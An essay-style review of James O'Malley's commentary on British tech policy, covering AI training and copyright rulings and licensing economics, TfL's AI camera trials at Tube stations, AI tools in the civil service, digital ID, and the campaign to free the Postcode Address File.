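O'Malley's summary of American law is fair, but it makes the law sound more stable than it is. American developers rely on fair use, a defence that judges apply case by case. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on it within days of each other. One of them, William Alsup, held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, reports over 7 million pirated books and a resulting settlement of $1.5 billion.

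In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but largely because the authors had presented too little evidence that Meta's model harmed the market for their books. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works. The US Copyright Office endorsed this theory, known as market dilution, in 2025, but Public Knowledge's *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI* dismissed it as a fringe idea that treats an abundance of creative work as a harm.

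Neither ruling binds other judges, and rights-holders are still suing. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* describes a car photography company's lawsuit accusing Stability AI and others of training on at least 100,000 of its pictures without permission.

If American developers started losing these cases, O'Malley's argument would be only partly weakened, because it depends on just one permissive country having enough computers. Japan lets developers copy works to extract information, provided the purpose isn't to enjoy the work itself. Other countries are under pressure too. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* described a leaked Australian plan for an exemption with an opt-out, much like the one Britain had just given up.

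### Paying without tracing

The First World War comparison is a good reason to think nobody can calculate a royalty for each answer, but a licence doesn't need one. A developer can pay once to copy a publisher's archive, just as a reader pays for a book without reporting which ideas later proved useful. The Anthropic settlement came to roughly $3,000 a book, and nobody had to trace Claude's output to calculate it. British collecting societies already sell blanket licences for photocopying and share the money among authors and publishers. The News Media Association's *Big Tech 'Fantasy Economics' Fails* (2026) adds that some publishers have already licensed work to AI developers, and that others are building collective schemes.

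Such a scheme needs a record of which works the developer copied, which is another reason creators care about disclosure. The payments might also disappoint them. If a developer paid £100 million a year to train on a million books, each book would earn £100 a year, before the publisher took a share. In *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won't Make Anything "Fair"*, Moody doubts that publishers would pass on much of the money. A developer may also never find the owners of old blog posts and anonymous photographs.

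Compulsory licensing could also favour Google and OpenAI, which can afford to license large archives, over start-ups that can't. This seems a stronger objection than the one about tracing.

### What restriction would cost

O'Malley cites a Public First study, paid for by Microsoft, which estimates that AI could add £510 billion to British GDP under the most permissive rules but only £290 billion under the strictest. Three publishing bodies paid another consultancy, Oliver & Ohlbaum, to criticise it along with two similar studies. O'Malley tells his readers that Microsoft and publishers funded this work, but the News Media Association is the only one of the three publishing bodies he names.

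The £510 billion is Public First's estimate of everything AI would contribute to annual GDP by 2035 if Britain had a full exception. Only £220 billion of this, the difference between the two figures, is the estimated effect of copyright. To calculate this, Public First estimated which tasks AI could help with in each industry, then reduced the benefit where rules would limit data or delay new products.

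An opt-out with transparency rules, similar to the European system, costs only £60 billion in this model. The other £160 billion comes from requiring a licence for everything. That £160 billion depends on the large assumptions that British companies would get new AI models later than the rest of Europe, and that the models would work less well in everyday use because companies might avoid tasks such as uploading a document for analysis.

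That is hard to reconcile with what already happens. British law already requires permission for most commercial text and data mining, yet in Public First's own survey 75% of small businesses and 91% of large ones had tried AI tools. British rules could produce the biggest losses only if they affected models trained abroad and what people do with them. But O'Malley bases his case against restriction on the claim that British rules can't keep British works out of those models.

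O'Malley can't fairly count the economic cost of regulating every chatbot against a rule that applies only to British data centres. If the government restricts only training done in Britain, accountants and hospitals can keep using ChatGPT and the country keeps most of the growth, but creators gain little. If it also sets conditions for imported models, the economic cost rises, but creators have more to gain.

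Oliver & Ohlbaum mainly complain that none of the studies shows a net gain for the country. They argue that the modellers treat copyright as the main obstacle to AI, when skills, computing power, energy and land matter more. The studies also leave out the growing market for licences and any losses in the creative industries, which contribute about £146 billion a year. CCIA's *Oliver & Ohlbaum's attack on UK AI sector research* (2026), a reply from a technology trade body that had commissioned one of the studies, objects that the studies were meant to estimate specific effects and shouldn't have to cover everything. That is a reasonable defence of the researchers, but a minister choosing a policy still needs to know the losses as well as the gains.

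O'Malley quotes officials' judgement that current law is a "significant constraint" on training competitive general-purpose models in Britain. But the government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* also describes the current rules' effect on the economy as uncertain. Ministers were unsure how much investment a reform would attract, and how much the country would benefit from it.

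The Anthropic example doesn't settle the matter. Copyright law applies where the copying happens, so a company headquartered in London could keep training its models in American data centres. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London despite the narrow exception. Anthropic also had a reason to look abroad that was unrelated to copyright, since the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had threatened to punish it for refusing to let its technology be used for mass surveillance.

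Anthropic was still an American company in December 2026, but it had recruited Matt Clifford for a global lobbying role. Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan had urged British ministers to loosen the rules on text and data mining. He planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest.

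## AI in public services and the campaign for open government data

### AI cameras at stations

Blackhorse Road, an Underground station in north-east London, has seven ticket gates. Most passengers go in during the morning and come out in the evening, so staff can reverse some of the gates, but they don't do it often. In 2019 Transport for London tested a system in which an AI camera counted the people approaching from each side and timed their queues, and software worked out when another gate should change direction.

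TfL was very cautious. O'Malley explains in *This TfL AI experiment reveals how Tube station capacity could be increased* that only one gate switched by itself. For four others, the software sent requests to a tablet for staff to accept or decline, and the two wide gates stayed on manual. The live trial lasted just under two weeks. The headline results of about 30% more passengers through the gates and up to 90% less queuing come from a simulation that used the trial's data but made every gate automatic. A different mathematical model of the queues gave a 76% reduction. One reader noted that it is annoying when a gate turns red just as you reach it, and a simulation could easily miss such confusion.

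O'Malley joked that he would have "recklessly" automated all the gates. Enlarging Bank station cost about £700 million, so even a fraction of that 30% would be a bargain if it took only cameras and software. But TfL told him it had done nothing more with the idea since 2019. He suspects it was short of money and then had to deal with the pandemic.

From October 2022 to September 2023, TfL ran a more ambitious trial at Willesden Green, in north-west London. It connected the station's CCTV cameras, which were about 20 years old, to AI software that sent alerts to supervisors' iPads. TfL listed 77 possible uses and tried 11, including spotting people on the track, wheelchair users and passengers who stood over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds. O'Malley obtained the documents and promised his readers a "jaw-dropping" story, in a passage skybrian quoted in the forum thread *Transport for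 London's AI Tube station experiment*.

TfL had wanted the software to recognise aggression but gave up, partly because of the training data this would have needed. The software instead looked for raised arms, which are common in violent situations. Staff who couldn't reach their radios could also raise their arms to alert a supervisor silently. O'Malley admired the workaround, though he noted that people sometimes raise their arms for other reasons.

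The alert counts below come from TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* and include the staff's own tests.

| What the software looked for | Alerts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 | At first, children following a parent through the gates set it off |
| People in restricted areas | over 7,000 | Train drivers kept setting it off at one platform gate |
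| Standing over the yellow line | 2,194 | Staff made many more safety announcements |
| Bikes and e-scooters | 644 | The software confused e-scooters with children's scooters, and TfL switched this off |
| Raised arms | 66 | Staff reported no violence during the trial |
| Wheelchairs | 59 | Staff could warn people that the station has no lift |

Nobody reported any violence, so the raised-arms alarm was never used in a real emergency. Weapons detection wasn't either; TfL tested it at night by having a police firearms officer carry a handgun and a machete.

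Many of the unwanted alerts were accurate. The litter detector reliably found newspapers and paper cups, which irritated staff so much that TfL disabled it. Supervisors received about 55 alerts a day and acknowledged just over 60% of them, sometimes hours or days late. They acknowledged only 36% of safeguarding alerts, such as those for someone leaning over the platform edge. Use of the system was voluntary, and TfL concluded that it should consider making the system essential equipment. That might help, but a supervisor answering 55 alerts a day has less time to look at the platform. The software spotted several people who had fallen and needed help. But TfL counted alerts rather than injuries avoided, so its figures can't show how much safer the station became.

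O'Malley also worried about civil liberties. He pointed out that nothing technical would stop cameras like these from recognising individual faces or political symbols, and that Londoners can hardly avoid the Tube. The trial gives some support to this concern. TfL began by blurring every face, which it presented as a basic design principle, and keeping images for 14 days. When it extended the trial after six months, it unblurred the faces of suspected fare evaders and planned to keep images of repeat offenders for longer. It updated its privacy assessment first, and the change affected only people whom the software had flagged. The extension produced no cases against repeat offenders, because station staff filed too few reports.

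TfL had taken the idea from Network Rail, which runs Britain's main railway infrastructure. O'Malley (2024), in *Here's how Network Rail is using that crazy AI camera tech*, listed tests at eight large stations, including Euston and Leeds, and at two small ones in Yorkshire and Devon. He found them almost as amazing as TfL's. A month later the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch released documents about the project. As Lancefield (2024) reported in *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers' emotions*, Network Rail had sent pictures of passengers to Amazon software that estimated their age and sex. It had also written that reading their emotions could help to "maximise advertising and retail revenue". Network Rail said that it never analysed emotions and that it had stopped the demographic analysis.

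Big Brother Watch accepted that technology could make railways safer, but objected that Network Rail had mixed safety tools with what the group called pseudoscience, without telling the public. This seems to me a good test for such schemes, since a passenger might accept a camera used to detect falls but refuse one used to sell adverts.

TfL told O'Malley that it was considering a second phase and would consult the public before any wider use. By January 2025, TfL was testing software that spots objects on the tracks at Custom House, on the Docklands Light Railway, according to ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* (2025). The OECD's *Live Facial Recognition Trial Raises Privacy Concerns at London Tube Stations* (2026) describes a joint trial that TfL and the British Transport Police began in 2026, starting at Victoria, in which cameras compare passengers' faces with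 police watchlists. The system immediately deletes images of people who don't match, but human rights groups still object.

### AI in government offices

On 14 January 2025, the day after Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan came out, O'Malley wrote that it was "worth taking seriously" and would probably shape the government's long-term plans. He was exasperated with the political reporters at the launch. Given the chance to question Keir Starmer about AI, Christopher Hope of GB News asked whether Rachel Reeves would still be chancellor at the next election. O'Malley offered five better questions, available only to paying subscribers.

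He was also hopeful about the machinery of government. That March he published what he called an epic on how a "British DOGE", a name borrowed from Elon Musk's cost-cutting team in Washington, was rebuilding the state. In July he tried to convince Martin Robbins that the new GOV.UK app heralded a transformation of the British state, as he mentions in O'Malley (2025), *Why I'm worried that Nigel Farage will break the British state*.

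Ministers had similar hopes. The New Statesman (2026) quotes Simon Case, then head of the civil service, on a cabinet meeting at which ministers began to see AI as "the way out of this problem". But months earlier, Clifford had said that government had no convenient gaps for AI to fill, and that finding any savings would mean dismantling and rebuilding parts of the state.

In January 2026 the government reported that it had met its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 actions (DSIT, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2026). That is fast for a single year, but the count is the government's own, and a department can meet a commitment without improving any public service.

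The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a team of government engineers, started in the Cabinet Office under the Conservatives, and Labour moved it to DSIT. One of its first tools was Redbox, a chatbot for civil servants. *Welcome to the i.AI* traces the idea to a civil servant at a hackathon, an event where programmers build something quickly. By early 2025 i.AI had a package of tools called Humphrey, after the scheming official in the sitcom *Yes Minister*. One of them, Consult, sorts thousands of responses to a public consultation within hours, as UKAuthority explains in *DSIT unveils Humphrey AI package for civil service*.

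i.AI retired Redbox in December 2025. The trade department had been developing its own version for two years and kept it going as DBT Assist. Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026), in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, explain that their users now choose a tool for a particular job instead of facing a blank chat. One tool checks advice to ministers for weak arguments, for instance, and another looks up companies in internal databases. O'Malley had noticed the same problem with the empty box in ChatGPT. So Redbox's retirement doesn't show that the work was wasted, although it does suggest that a general chatbot was only a starting point.

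Evidence on time saved is mixed. Bowie (2026), in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, reports that only about 26% of civil servants say AI saves them more than an hour a week, while 71% expect it to change their job significantly within five years. In a trade union survey of more than 2,000 civil service managers, nearly two in three had used AI, but nine in ten of those used it only for basic administration.

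The better results come from tools with one job. Justice Transcribe takes notes at meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise. It summarised more than 150,000 meetings in about five months and saved over 25,000 hours, or about ten minutes a meeting. Another tool, Extract, turns old planning maps and documents into searchable data. A senior official who runs AI programmes told Bowie that Extract leaves the government with a lasting asset, but that good evidence is lacking for general office assistants such as Microsoft Copilot.

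O'Malley's own experience with ChatGPT may be a poor guide to using AI in public services. He can change how he works in an afternoon, whereas a civil servant may need data from several old systems that don't connect. The National Audit Office's chief analyst considers such systems the biggest barrier to AI in government and would repair them before building AI on top.

### Digital identity

Disconnected records are also part of O'Malley's case for digital ID. He used to be sceptical of identity cards and changed his mind in June 2025, when the think tank Labour Together proposed a "BritCard" that people would carry on their phones. Employers must already check that new staff have the right to work in Britain, and landlords make similar checks on tenants. O'Malley argues in *The "BritCard" digital ID proposal is a good idea* that no government will abolish these checks, so the government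 may as well make them easier. A reliable record could also protect people from the state. In the Windrush scandal, the government wrongly deported dozens of long-term legal residents who lacked the right paperwork.

After Starmer adopted the idea of digital ID that autumn, O'Malley (2025) argued in *The Building Blocks For Labour's Digital ID Plans Already Exist* that the government had already built most of what it needed, including a common login and much of a digital wallet. He thought a single number for each person would be more useful. Departments have no reliable way to match a National Insurance record with a driving licence, so people who move house have to tell each department separately.

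Nearly three million people signed a petition against the scheme. Statewatch's *Joint briefing on the "do not introduce digital ID cards" parliamentary petition* lists their concerns, including privacy, security and the risk that the government would keep finding new uses for the ID. The digital rights group EFF added that right-to-work checks already exist, and saw little evidence that digital ID would reduce illegal immigration.

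Some critics feared what Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, might do with a digital ID system. O'Malley accepted the reply that an oppressive government could build its own anyway, so it would be better to have one with legal safeguards now. He underestimated how much a head start matters. If existing databases make digital ID quick and cheap for Labour to introduce, a later government could abuse a finished system even more quickly and cheaply. O'Malley acknowledged the trade-off and urged people to stay vigilant about it. Andy Burnham eventually cancelled the scheme.

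### Who owns an address

O'Malley's longest-running campaign is about address records. When someone builds a house, the council gives it a street address, such as 29 Acacia Road. Royal Mail, a private company with a Czech owner, adds the postcode. GeoPlace, which is jointly owned by the mapping agency Ordnance Survey and the association of local councils, assigns a Unique Property Reference Number (UPRN). All the flats in a block can share a postcode, but each has its own UPRN, so the fire brigade can tell which flat is on fire.

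Anyone has been able to download the UPRNs for free since 2020, but they are of little use on their own. To find out which UPRN belongs to 29 Acacia Road, a developer has to pay for Royal Mail's Postcode Address File (PAF) or an Ordnance Survey product that includes PAF data.

Suppose you want to make an app that reminds people when to put their bins out. You need a licence for the address data, which cost about £6,000 a year in early 2024, according to O'Malley's *Here's the plan to actually liberate the Postcode Address File* (2024). By 2026, when he wrote *Britain's geospatial data is a huge mess*, it cost £7,525. If you charge £5 a year for the app, you need 1,505 customers just to cover the licence. You also have to buy the licence before you launch, when you don't yet know whether anybody wants the app.

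O'Malley calls this an "innovation tax", and cheerfully admits that he keeps using the phrase because it sounds persuasive. The money goes to Royal Mail rather than the Treasury, so it isn't literally a tax, but it can put off small developers in the same way. In March 2025 the think tank UK Day One published a paper on opening up geospatial data (data about where things are) that listed O'Malley as an author. He told readers in *A significant UK think-tanking is backing the campaign to liberate the Postcode* that his only contribution was coining "innovation tax".

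His favourite parallel is GPS. The US government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until Bill Clinton ended the practice in 2000. People went on to build things that the system's military designers had never imagined, from precision farming to Pokémon Go. The comparison illustrates how hard it is to predict what people will build with open data, but it probably exaggerates the likely gain. Clinton made a far better signal available to everyone, whereas many British businesses already buy address data and would mainly save money. The new benefit would come from apps that the fee currently prevents, which nobody can count.

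The restrictions also cause harm beyond the fee. The Department for Transport has been building a free digital map of the rules on every road, including parking restrictions. As O'Malley understands it, Ordnance Survey, a government-owned company, worried that the map could gradually reveal the address data it sells. The two compromised by having the software shift each location by a few dozen centimetres, which makes the map slightly inaccurate.

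### How to make addresses free, and who would pay

In late 2023 the Centre for Public Data published a briefing by Anna Powell-Smith, Peter Wells and Amber Dellar, which offers several ways to free the PAF. O'Malley sets out three and has no strong preference among them:

1. Parliament could transfer address management from Royal Mail to a new public body, which would publish the file for free.
2. The government could leave Royal Mail in charge but require it to give the data away, perhaps under the same rules that make it deliver to remote islands. This might bring weaker oversight and leave some intellectual property restrictions in place.
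3. Ordnance Survey could buy a licence for the whole country. It would need a subsidy or a new legal status, because at present it has to pay for itself.

If the PAF were free to use, Royal Mail would lose the licence fees that currently pay for keeping it up to date. One of O'Malley's readers replied that the PAF wasn't very profitable, making less than £2 million on revenue of £18 million in 2005–06. A charge of £60 on each new home would raise the same £18 million if Britain built 300,000 homes a year. At 200,000 homes, the charge would be £90, still a tiny fraction of the price of a house.

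Those accounts are two decades old, and another reader thought both figures must have risen hugely since. O'Malley estimates that taking address management back from Royal Mail would cost "low-ish millions", which looks too low if the government also had to replace the fees every year. But the benefits could be larger. The UK Day One paper cites an EU estimate that free geospatial data will add as much as €2 billion a year to its members' economies by 2028. Britain's economy is less than a fifth of the size of the EU's, so a similar gain here would be under €400 million. If addresses accounted for even a tenth of that, they would be worth more than the £18 million. O'Malley's case would be stronger with before-and-after evidence from Denmark or the Netherlands, which have already opened their data.

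Support for the campaign crosses party lines. In 2023 O'Malley and his allies put their case to Jonathan Reynolds, then Labour's shadow business secretary. In *Odds and Ends #31*, published in 2024, O'Malley celebrated endorsements from a Liberal Democrat candidate for mayor of London and a Conservative candidate for mayor of West Yorkshire. Gordon Brown's government had set a precedent in 2010 by getting Ordnance Survey to release some of its maps for free. Labour is now in power again, but the PAF fee has gone up.

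In 2026 O'Malley saw the National Data Library as an opportunity for the campaign. Labour had promised the library in its manifesto to make public data easier to share. He calls it "a catchphrase in search of a policy" and thinks that makes it useful, because ministers could still decide to fill it with addresses, maps and property records. A team in DSIT had spent a couple of years working out what the library should be. DSIT closed that July, and the campaigners now have to persuade new ministers.
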